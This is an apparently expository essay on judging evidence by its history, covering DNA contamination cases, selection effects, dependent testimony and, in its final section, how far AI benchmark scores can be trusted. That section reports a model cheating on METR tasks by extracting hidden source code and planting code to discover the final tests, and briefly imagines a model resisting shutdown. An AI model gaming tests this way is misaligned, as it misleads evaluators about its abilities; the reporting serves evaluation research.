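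Repeating a test helps only against mistakes that the second test wouldn't share. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The evidence against him included a DNA match, but the laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the rapist's, and the mixture looked like a single profile that matched Durham's. Another analyst reading the same mixture the same way would have made the same mistake. Later tests excluded Durham, and he left prison in 1997.

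### The Phantom of Heilbronn

Contamination can mislead even when the laboratory compares the profiles correctly. German police spent more than fifteen years looking for a woman whose DNA kept turning up at crime scenes. According to the broadcaster DW, the trail led to 40 places in south-west Germany, France and Austria. BBC News' *'DNA bungle' haunts German police* (2009) reports that investigators linked her to six murders. The press called her the Phantom of Heilbronn, after the city where one of the victims, a young police officer, was killed in 2007. According to *Time*, no camera had ever recorded her, and witnesses sometimes described someone who looked like a man.

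The DNA came from a woman who worked at a factory and had contaminated the cotton swabs that police used to collect samples. She had nothing to do with the crimes. Investigators were wrong to infer that she had been at the scenes, but the profiles matched because they all came from her, so the match was neither a coincidence nor a false positive in the sense of the formula. As with the red fibres on the T-shirt, the source of the trace didn't show how it got there. A more discriminating test would have made investigators even more certain that they were looking for one woman.

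More matches from the same supply of swabs did little to favour a serial offender over contamination, even though each new scene seemed to add to the evidence against her. If the swabs were contaminated, her DNA could appear wherever police used them.

Investigators discovered the error while trying to identify a burned corpse, which they thought might be a male asylum seeker's. DW reports that they found the phantom's DNA in his file but not in a new sample taken from his fingerprint card. According to Time, they used a different swab for the second test.

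Finding a woman's DNA on a man's fingerprints from an asylum application supported contamination, because a woman who went from crime to crime was very unlikely to have left it there, while a contaminated swab could leave it there as easily as anywhere else. The second swab tested whether the DNA had been on the card. If it had, the new swab would probably have picked it up again. If a clean swab would miss DNA on the card 20 per cent of the time, finding none would favour contamination of the first swab by a factor of about 5, in addition to the support from the first result.

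The swabs were sterile, but sterilisation kills microbes and doesn't necessarily destroy DNA. The Local's *'Phantom killer' cotton swabs were not made for crime scenes* reports that the manufacturer, Greiner Bio-One, denied having made them for crime scene use. The International Organization for Standardization now has a standard, ISO 18385, for reducing human DNA contamination in products used to collect, store and analyse biological samples. ISO's *DNA A perfect match… almost* uses the phantom case to explain why the standard matters.

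Clean swabs remove only one source of contamination. *Forensic trace DNA* identifies four stages at which irrelevant DNA can get into a sample: before the crime, between the crime and the securing of the scene, during the investigation of the scene, and in the laboratory. A person who touched a door handle the day before a burglary may have left DNA there, and no later precaution will keep it out of the sample.

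More sensitive tests can make the problem worse because they detect smaller amounts of stray DNA. For this reason, *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* recommends common rules for databases that hold the profiles of laboratory staff, crime-scene officers and others who might contaminate samples. Analysts can check a crime-scene profile against these databases before anyone looks for an offender. A database that covered only police and laboratories would have missed the woman at the factory.

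### Evidence about evidence

The fact that the swabs were contaminated bears on who killed the officer in Heilbronn only because it changes what the DNA shows. Lawyers and philosophers call such information *ancillary evidence*, meaning evidence about the strength of other evidence. Prakken gives a witness's credibility as the typical example.

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence, divided a witness's credibility into three attributes, each of which can fail separately:

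- *Veracity*: does the witness believe what he says?
- *Objectivity*: did his senses give him evidence for what he believes, or did he believe it because he expected or wanted it to be true?
- *Observational sensitivity*: did the thing that his senses gave evidence of really happen?

Prakken reconstructs testimony as a chain of defeasible inferences. When a witness says that he saw a man by a barn, the listener infers the memory from the statement, the observation from the memory and the man's presence from the observation. A motive to lie would undercut the first step, a bad memory the second and poor light the third.

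Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question passes through three stages: a witness's senses, his belief and his statement. If each stage passes on the answer it receives with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise, the final statement is correct with probability (1 + 0.8³)/2, or 0.756. The likelihood ratio of his statement is 0.756/0.244, about 3.1. Ancillary evidence that he was completely honest would raise it to about 4.6. If he also believed exactly what his senses indicated, the ratio would rise only to 9, because his senses would still be wrong 10% of the time.

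Prakken illustrates attacks on testimony with *Commonwealth v. Umilian*, a Massachusetts murder case from 1901. Umilian, a farm labourer, was accused of killing his colleague Jedrusik, who had tried to stop Umilian's marriage by sending the priest a false accusation. The falsehood helped explain why Umilian might have wanted revenge. One witness testified that the accusation was false, but he was a discharged employee with a motive to discredit Umilian, and this motive was ancillary evidence that undercut his testimony.

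According to Prakken, probabilistic networks tend to obscure the difference between direct and ancillary evidence, because they combine everything into one probability distribution. They also need numbers that are rarely available in court. Schum observed that ancillary evidence matters most when nobody has frequencies to estimate the probabilities from. Prakken therefore uses Pollock's logic, which can represent the fact that a laboratory sometimes makes mistakes. But a court that has a usable error rate also needs the probability calculation, which shows that an error rate of one in a thousand limits a match's likelihood ratio to 1,000.

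Ancillary evidence can show that an overall error rate doesn't fit the case before a court. In Pollock's logic, information about a narrower class overrides conflicting information about a wider one, a rule Prakken calls subproperty defeat. A laboratory may report a false match in one comparison in a thousand overall, but in one in fifty when a sample mixes two people's DNA. If the crime scene sample was a mixture, the court should use the one-in-fifty rate.

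### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin?

Someone might object that examining a claim's history commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from rather than on its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene occurred to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a poor source of information about molecules, but benzene does have a ring structure.

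The example shows that a claim with a bad origin can still be true, and asking about provenance doesn't require denying this. If the daydream had been the only reason to believe in the ring, nobody should have believed in it. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained which compounds benzene forms. Once they had that evidence, where Kekulé got the idea no longer mattered, so the evidence screened off the daydream in the sense used for the copied manuscripts.

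A listener can't check testimony in this way. When a witness says that he saw Umilian by the barn, his statement is evidence only because of how it came about. The same sentence would be worthless as evidence if it came from a parrot, or from someone who was in another town.

A person commits a fallacy if she treats a claim's bad origin as proof that the claim is false. If a witness would have made his statement whatever had happened, it is no evidence either way. His statement counts against the claim only if he was more likely to make it if the claim were false than if it were true. The contamination in the Heilbronn case made the evidence for a female serial killer worthless, but investigators could not infer from it alone that no woman had committed any of the crimes.

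Expert testimony falls between these cases. Prakken discusses an expert called as a witness by a company that funded his past research. If he explains his calculations, other experts can check them, and a calculation doesn't become wrong because a company paid for it. But most jurors can't follow the mathematics, and those who can may miss a mistake. The expert may also have left out results that didn't suit the company, which nobody can discover by checking the results he included. His funding therefore remains relevant to the parts of his testimony that other people can't check.

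### Who vouches for the record?

The second objection is that provenance records are also traces. Someone wrote the custody log and could have forged it, so a sceptic can ask for the log's provenance, then for that record's provenance, and so on without end. W3C's standard lets people continue as far as they like. They can group provenance statements into a *bundle* and then record the bundle's provenance, as W3C's *Provenance Working Group* explains. They can also record the provenance of agents. But *The PROV Data Model*, part of the documentation for prov, software that implements the standard, warns that these records contain what somebody has asserted. Two people can give conflicting accounts of the same thing, and both accounts are valid under the standard.

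In defeasible reasoning, a trace can count as evidence before anyone has certified its whole history, so the regress doesn't prevent us from using traces. A court can accept a log by default and examine it more closely if a seal turns out to be broken. A sceptic who argues that the log is forged must also accept some evidence without certifying its whole history, since any evidence he offers has a history of its own.

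Relying on defaults can do harm, however. The police in the Heilbronn case wrongly assumed for years that their swabs carried no human DNA. The more a conclusion depends on a single kind of trace, the more effort people should put into looking for exceptions to the default before they act on the conclusion.

A record can also be useful when nobody is certain of the record's own history. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone swapped two samples, and that a swap would certainly have produced a match with an innocent suspect. The likelihood ratio of the match is then at most 100. Now suppose the custody log shows nothing irregular. An honest log would never show an irregularity if there had been no swap, and would miss 1 swap in 20. If the log is certainly honest, the probability of a swap falls to about 1 in 1,980, and the upper limit on the likelihood ratio rises to about 1,980.

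If there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone made up the log and would have made it look clean whatever had happened, the ceiling is about 680. Further records could raise the ceiling to 1,980 by showing that the log is genuine, or return it to 100 by showing that the log is worthless. Records that bear only on whether the log is genuine can't move the ceiling outside that range. The ceiling would fall below 100 only if the records also suggested that a swap had taken place, for example by showing that someone forged the log to hide one.

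Investigators can often check a trace's history without following it further back. The police who resampled the fingerprint card needed a swab with a different history from the first, not the factory's records or proof that those records were honest. Another swab from the same box might have carried the same woman's DNA and seemed to confirm the original result.

The published accounts of the phantom raise the same problem. BBC News reports that the woman whose DNA was on the swabs worked in a factory in Bavaria, while Hallam's *Smoking gun* describes her as an employee of the company that carried out the DNA tests. ISO reports that the DNA that revealed the contamination was found on the burned body, while DW reports that it was found in the asylum seeker's file. All the accounts attribute the phantom to contaminated swabs, but their agreement would count for less if they all relied on the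 press conference that officials held in Heilbronn.

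## Selected traces and traces with a shared origin

The newspapers that agreed about the phantom may all have repeated one press conference, where somebody chose what to say. A shared source and selective disclosure both affect how much a set of reports counts as evidence, even if every report is accurate.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a company trains its sales staff to lie to customers. If it does, 30 per cent of its recorded calls contain a lie. If it doesn't, 5 per cent do. She draws one transcript at random and finds a lie in it. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.05 = 6.

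Now suppose a campaigner searches twenty transcripts for a lie and sends her one that contains one. If the company trains its staff to lie, the probability that he finds at least one such transcript is 1 − 0.7^20, or 0.999. If it doesn't, the probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 0.64. The ratio is only about 1.6, because he would probably have found one to send either way.

| Transcripts searched | Probability of finding a lie if the company trains staff to lie | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
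|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The inspector would learn far more from all twenty transcripts, because the campaigner could send her the same one whether six contained lies or only one did. The full set would favour the hypothesis that the company trains its staff to lie by a factor of about 650 if six contained lies, and the opposite hypothesis by a factor of about 55 if only one did.

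### The rule of selection as part of the evidence

The change from 6 to 1.6 is a *selection effect*, a change in what a trace shows caused by how somebody chose it. Yudkowsky explains how to allow for such effects in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on Read the Sequences. A listener should update on the reported fact and also on the fact that a speaker with a particular way of choosing what to report reported it.

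His example is a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

- If he decided before flipping to report those three, whatever they showed, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability is 0.89.
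- If he always names three heads when there are at least three, picking them at random, the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability is 0.59.
- If he names every head, the other seven flips were tails. The ratio is 1/16 and the probability is 0.06.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. Suppose the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two. He would then open door 2 half the time if the money were behind door 1, and every time if it were behind door 3. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the money, and the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money,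 she should keep door 1.

An advocate's decision to stop talking can also be evidence. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a salesman who lists signs that a box contains a diamond. The listener's probability should rise with each sign, then drop sharply when the salesman says "Therefore", because he evidently has no more signs to offer. For example, suppose the campaigner sends the inspector every lie he finds in his twenty transcripts, one at a time. When the third arrives, she knows he found at least three, and the ratio is about 13. If he then tells her there are no more, the ratio falls to 1.2.

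A weak argument can count against the claim it is meant to support. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* describes a statistical model in which this happens once the listener allows for arguments the speaker left out. If the campaigner searches twenty calls and reports nothing worse than a rude salesman, the inspector can infer that he found no lies. The absence of lies favours an honest company by a factor of about 450, so the rudeness would have to be very strong evidence of dishonesty to outweigh it.

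Yudkowsky warns, however, that people can misuse the point about selection to dismiss any evidence they dislike. Someone who has studied a dispute for years probably already knows the best arguments for her own side, so an opponent's one-sided speech gives her no reason to think there are further arguments in her favour. A listener who is new to the dispute has much more reason to ask what the speaker left out.

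Courts deal with selection by letting each side present its own evidence. One side or the other has a motive to produce almost any relevant item, so together they should produce nearly everything. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when a question has two possible answers, but points out that many questions have more. The method also depends on both sides being able to search for evidence. If only the campaigner has access to the recordings, a lawyer for the company can't supply the nineteen transcripts that the campaigner left out.

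### When silence is bad news

Sometimes the inspector can work out what an interested party is hiding. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can conceal any of the information but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check his claims. Milgrom proves that the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

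Suppose, for example, that a product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and every seller has a certificate showing the grade. If buyers took silence to mean an average product, grade 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. The average among silent sellers would fall to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose, and buyers would end up treating silence as a 1.

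Milgrom's own proof takes fewer steps. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. A buyer who understands how the salesman chooses will estimate quality correctly on average. Since the buyer's estimates are never too low, they can't be too high either. The proof assumes that the buyer responds sensibly to any report. Otherwise the buyer could ignore every report, and the salesman would have no reason to make an informative one.

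The result also requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of information. The seller can then report the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An inspector with time to read only one transcript out of twenty is in much the same position.

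A seller's silence is weaker evidence of a bad product if he may have nothing to report. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces only good results, so a buyer can't tell whether his silence follows a bad result or an inconclusive one. If half of all products are good and a fifth of tests are inconclusive, all sellers of bad products and one in five sellers of good products stay silent. The likelihood ratio of silence for a good product against a bad one is therefore 0.2, and the probability that the product is good falls from 0.5 to 0.17 rather than to zero.

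Even the highest-quality sellers sometimes stay silent. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study which found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings don't disclose them, while relatively good ones do disclose theirs to stand out from lower-rated restaurants. A customer who applied Milgrom's result there without checking its assumptions would avoid some of the cleanest restaurants.

### The database search in the Puckett case

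A long search greatly weakened the evidence from the campaigner's transcript. Statisticians and lawyers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether searching a DNA database weakens the evidence from a match in the same way.

In 1972, investigators collected traces from Diana Sylvester, who had been raped and murdered in California. Many years later, a search of 338,000 DNA profiles found only one match, John Puckett. According to Probably?'s *False positives*, an expert estimated that 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men had the profile. The only other evidence was Puckett's earlier rape convictions and the fact that he had been in the area. Bicka Barlow, the DNA expert for the defence, argued that the match probability should be multiplied by the size of the database. This gives 338,000/1,100,000, or about 0.31, and reduces the likelihood ratio from 1.1 million to about 3.25.

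Barlow was following a 1996 report by the US National Research Council. A stricter report in 1992 had recommended using the match from the search only as grounds for testing further places on the chromosomes, and telling the jury only about those further tests. The 1996 report's chapter on the subject, National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, compares a database search to tossing coins. If someone tosses twenty coins once and all land heads, which has a probability of about one in a million, this is evidence that the coins are biased. But if she repeats the experiment often enough, she should expect twenty heads at some point even from fair coins.

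The chapter then considers the chance of a match when the person who left the DNA is not in the database. If each of N profiles has a probability p of matching by chance, the probability of at least one match is at most N × p. For Puckett's database, this upper limit is 0.31, and the exact figure is about 0.26 if the profiles are independent.

Balding and Donnelly (1996) argue in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* that a match found this way is slightly stronger evidence than a match found by testing only the suspect. The search shows that the suspect's profile matches and that nobody else's in the database does. If the suspect left the DNA, someone else in the database could match only by coincidence. If he didn't, someone else could also match because that person left it. The absence of other matches is therefore more probable if the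 suspect is the source, so it raises the likelihood ratio a little.

They test the opposing view by imagining a database of everyone on Earth. If exactly one person matches, and the laboratory has made no mistake, that person must be the source. But a search of everyone was certain to produce a match, so anyone who discounts a match because the search was likely to find one would have to call this match worthless. A defence lawyer could also exploit the discount. If police had tested only his client, he could demand a search of a large database and then argue that finding no other match had weakened the case.

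*DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) reports that Dawid and Mortera's 1996 work supports the same conclusion. The statistician Anders Stockmarr reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. *The Evidential Value in the DNA Database Search Controversy* (2003) points out that both sides use likelihood ratios. They get different answers because they compare different hypotheses. Multiplying by the size of the database helps to answer whether the source is *someone in the database*, while Balding and Donnelly's ratio helps to answer whether the source is *this suspect*.

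Some invented prior probabilities show how the answers fit together. Suppose that 2 million men, including everyone in the database, could have left the DNA in the Sylvester case, and that each is equally likely to have done so.

| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is someone in the database | 338,000 to 1,662,000, or about 0.20 | 3.25 | 0.66 |
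| The source is Puckett | 1 to 1,999,999 | about 1.32 million | 0.66 |

The likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 400,000, but the prior odds differ by the same factor in the opposite direction. The posterior odds must be equal because, after a search with a single match, Puckett is the only person in the database who could be the source. Both calculations give a probability of about 0.40 that he is. If only Puckett had been tested, his match would have given 0.35, so excluding the others strengthened the case against him.

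A trial concerns one person, so Balding and Donnelly's hypotheses are the right ones for a court. Donnelly and Friedman acknowledge that the whole case may still be weaker when police find a suspect through a search, because there may be little other evidence against him. They add that evidence found afterwards may be less reliable if the match influenced it. For example, a victim who identifies a man after hearing that his DNA matched may be responding partly to that news.

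A jury could still go wrong with either figure. Jurors who hear only "1 in 1.1 million" may forget how many other men could have left the DNA. If they hear "about 1 in 3", they may apply it to Puckett himself and underrate the other evidence. If, before the match, that evidence made him ten times as likely as each of the other men to be the source, the probability after the match would be about 0.87 rather than 0.40. All these figures ignore handling errors, which also limit what a match can show.

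The search affects the two cases differently because only the campaigner left out results. The nineteen missing transcripts were evidence about the same company, and most of them probably counted in its favour. The results for the other 337,999 profiles were known, and each one excluded another possible source. If the campaigner had sent all twenty transcripts, the inspector would not have had to correct for selection either.

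### Adding up reports

Two former employees separately tell the inspector that the company trains its staff to lie. Suppose each would say this with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.05 if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 6. If the reports are conditionally independent, as the striped coats of separate descendants were, she can multiply the two ratios to get 36.

In symbols, two reports E1 and E2 are conditionally independent given a hypothesis H if

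P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

The likelihood ratios multiply if this holds under both H and its rival. The reports can still be related. If the inspector initially thinks the accusation is as likely to be true as false, she puts the probability that the second employee will make it at 0.175. After hearing the first employee's report, she should raise this to about 0.26, because that report makes the accusation more likely to be true.

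The reports are not conditionally independent if one employee may simply be repeating what the other said. Let c be the probability that the second employee copies the first, and would therefore make the accusation whenever the first does. The combined ratio is then

6 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.3] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.05]

| Probability of copying | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 15.3 |
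| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 6 |

If the second employee always copies, his report adds nothing. Even a one in ten chance of copying removes more than half of the reports' combined strength, because if the accusation were false, the two reports would rarely agree by accident and copying would be the most likely reason for their agreement. The inspector may learn more by finding out whether the employees talked to each other than by interviewing a third employee.

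Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, give the general rule for dependent evidence. The ratio for the second item has to take the first into account:

LR(E1 and E2) = LR(E1) × LR(E2 given E1)

In their example, a partial DNA match has a ratio of 100. An eyewitness would identify the suspect with probability 0.5 if he is the source and 0.1 if he isn't, which gives a ratio of 5. If the witness doesn't know about the match, the combined ratio is 500. A witness who has heard about the match is more likely to identify him in either case, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The identification then has a ratio of only 3, and the combined ratio is 300.

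The same knowledge makes the witness's evidence stronger if she doesn't recognise the suspect. The total would fall from 100 to about 56 with an uninformed witness, but to about 14 with an informed one, because she didn't recognise him even after hearing something that should have made her more likely to.

### Evidence about a common cause

In 1989, Elliott Sober examined what people assume when they prefer independent lines of evidence about a common cause. He connected the question to Hans Reichenbach's *principle of the common cause*. According to Reichenbach, a common cause explains why its effects tend to occur together, and the effects are conditionally independent given the state of the cause. Whether this is true of a set of traces depends on which cause the hypothesis describes.

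Suppose all the former employees who talk to the inspector worked at one branch. Their reports may be independent given what happened at that branch, but not given the company's policy. If the branch manager taught his staff to lie without head office's involvement, all their accusations would be more probable. The reports are evidence about the company only through what they show about the branch. Similarly, descendants that share part of their ancestry provide less evidence about a distant ancestor than descendants from separate lineages.

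This limits what the inspector can learn from one branch. Suppose the probability that a branch teaches its staff to lie is 0.9 if that is company policy and 0.2 if it isn't. Even if interviews with a hundred employees made her certain that the branch taught its staff to lie, the likelihood ratio for company policy would be only 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If she became certain that a second branch did the same, the ratio would rise to about 20, provided the branches acted independently given the policy. Interviewing a few people at each of several branches is therefore usually better than interviewing many at one.

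Dependence between reports weakens evidence when it makes false reports agree more often, but other kinds of dependence can strengthen it. Suppose the two employees are bitter rivals, and the second would support the first's accusation with probability 0.3 if it were true but only 0.01 if it were false. The combined ratio is then 6 × 0.3/0.01 = 180, five times what independent reports would give.

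### When repeating a test is better than varying it

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that varied evidence does not always support a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence, even when other things are equal. Many scientists and philosophers accept the claim that it does, which is called the *variety-of-evidence thesis*.

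In a simple version of their model, a detective wants to know whether a bloodstain came from a suspect. She can have it tested twice by one laboratory or once each by two. She gives each laboratory a probability r of being reliable, and a reliable laboratory always gets the right answer. An unreliable one reports a match with probability a, whatever the truth, and each of its reports is a fresh guess. The reliability of one laboratory tells her nothing about the other's. If both tests report a match, the likelihood ratios are

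One laboratory: [r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²]

Two laboratories: [r + (1 − r)a]² / [(1 − r)a]²

One laboratory provides the stronger evidence if (1 − r)(1 − a) is greater than one half. Both factors have to be fairly large, so the detective must think that the laboratory is probably unreliable and that an unreliable laboratory would seldom report a match.

| Probability that a laboratory is reliable (r) | Probability that an unreliable one reports a match (a) | Ratio with one laboratory | Ratio with two laboratories |
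|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 |

In the top row, two matches from one laboratory are good evidence that it is reliable, since guessing would produce both only 4 per cent of the time. If the detective initially thought the suspect as likely as not to be the source, the probability that the laboratory is reliable rises from 0.2 to about 0.76. If two laboratories report one match each, the probability that each is reliable rises to about 0.46. In the bottom row, an unreliable laboratory reports a match so often that repeating the test does less to show whether the laboratory is reliable. Using a second laboratory is then better, because it may be reliable even if the first is not.

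The advantage of repetition depends on assuming that an unreliable laboratory guesses afresh each time. This may be reasonable when a careless technician makes random mistakes. But the laboratories that found the phantom's DNA would have kept finding it however often they tested the same contaminated swab. If an unreliable laboratory always repeats its first answer, the second test adds nothing, and the ratio for one laboratory in the top row falls from 7.3 to 2.3, while the ratio for two laboratories with independent faults stays at 5.1.

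## Test results as evidence about AI systems

Retesting a contaminated swab doesn't reveal the contamination, and repeating a test of an AI system can miss the same kind of fault. Suppose a language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to predict text) is given the same hundred mathematics problems ten times and gets about 90 right each time. If the problems and their answers were in the text it learned from, these consistent scores wouldn't show whether it can do mathematics.

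A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The score is a trace from which people infer what a system can do and sometimes what it tends to do. Forensic scientists distinguish the source of a fibre from what its owner did. Testers need similar distinctions, because each inference from a correct answer to behaviour in use needs its own assumption.

| Inference | What it assumes |
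|---|---|
| From correct answers to a score | The marking accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and the tester has a good rule for which runs to count. |
| From a score to an ability | The system used the ability to get its answers, and the set-up let it use that ability fully. |
| From an ability to a disposition outside the test | The system would act this way unprompted, in situations that no tester designed. |

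The last inference, from what a model can do to what it tends to do, is the weakest. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes capability, being able to do something, from propensity, a tendency to attempt it. A model might try to stop researchers from shutting it down without knowing the commands that would work, or it might know the commands and use them only when someone tells it to. Evidence of a capability therefore doesn't establish a propensity, which needs separate evidence.

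*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses the term *construct validity* for whether a benchmark's score supports the claims people base on it. The paper cites Bean and colleagues, who found recurring problems in how benchmark designers define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks and score answers.

Construct validity is especially doubtful when researchers give a model a test designed for people. Some have described GPT-4 as anxious after it read accounts of trauma. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that nobody has specified what evidence would show that such a state corresponds to a human process rather than to text about that process. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of anxiety could fill in a questionnaire as an anxious person would, even if nothing in the model works like anxiety.

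Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models only continue patterns in text and form no beliefs, however human their answers look. Even if that is right, a test of ability can still be valid. A chess program chooses its moves differently from a grandmaster, but its victories still show that it can play chess. How a system produces its answers matters more when someone uses its score to predict how it will do on unfamiliar tasks, because two processes that give the same answers on the test may give different answers on those tasks.

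### Faulty tests and leaked answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark that OpenAI itself had published. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model must repair code from a description of a fault, without seeing the tests used to grade the repair. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

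The auditors had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One set of tests calls a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.

These flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, so the best models may have been near the limit of what the benchmark could measure. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, rates the benchmark "Flawed" and gives Epoch's earlier estimate of the error rate as 5–10%, which now looks too low. The 59.4% figure doesn't carry over to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. For the same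 reason, the audit would mostly have missed tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI also found signs of *contamination*, meaning that test problems or answers had been in the models' training data. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model recalled that the software's developers had added this parameter around version 4.1. If a model that had seen the published change would use the right name half the time, and one that had not would guess it once in a hundred attempts, the first would be 50 times as likely to pass the tests. Success on an unfair problem is therefore better evidence of what the model has seen than of how well it programs.

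To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies for up to fifteen turns each. One of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced details of a problem and its official solution when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so it could have leaked them to the models it questioned. OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest cases for leaks, then reviewed the published examples by hand. The results show that all the tested models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points each gained as a result.

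Both discoveries are undercutting defeaters. Faulty tests can fail a model that is able to solve the problem, and contamination can let a model pass without that ability. Neither is evidence that the models program better or worse than people had thought. The same audit can also provide a rebutting defeater for a narrower claim. If an engineer reads a rejected repair and finds that it works, she has evidence against the claim that the model failed to repair that fault.

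OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of an 80.3% score must come from broken ones. Some tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the problem human reviewers chose most often, while an automated review using AI agents put the share at 4.1%.

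### Counting runs in which the model cheated

Even when the tests work, someone has to decide which passes to count. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

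In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

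| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60% if she leaves those runs out, and 80% if she counts them as successes. Without cheating, the model might have solved all five of those tasks or none, so the runs are compatible with any rate from 30% to 80%.

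Cheating undercuts the inference from a pass to an ability, because a model that copies the expected answer would pass whether or not it could have found the answer itself. Counting the run as a failure goes further and treats the cheating as a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the model lacks the ability. This is sensible for estimating how much proper work the model delivers, but it may underestimate what the model can do. Excluding runs with cheating seems to fit an undercutting defeater better, but it works only if the model is as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it mostly cheats where it would otherwise fail, the remaining runs will overstate its ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding these runs also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

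METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and from the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. OpenAI supplied those scores, so METR's judgement depends partly on which ones OpenAI chose to share. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

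The runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated make the estimate of its ability unreliable, but they also support the claim that it tends to cheat, since nobody asked it to. METR cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

### The software around the model

To take a test, a model needs other software, called a *harness* or scaffold, that gives it the task, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it. Epoch AI found that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

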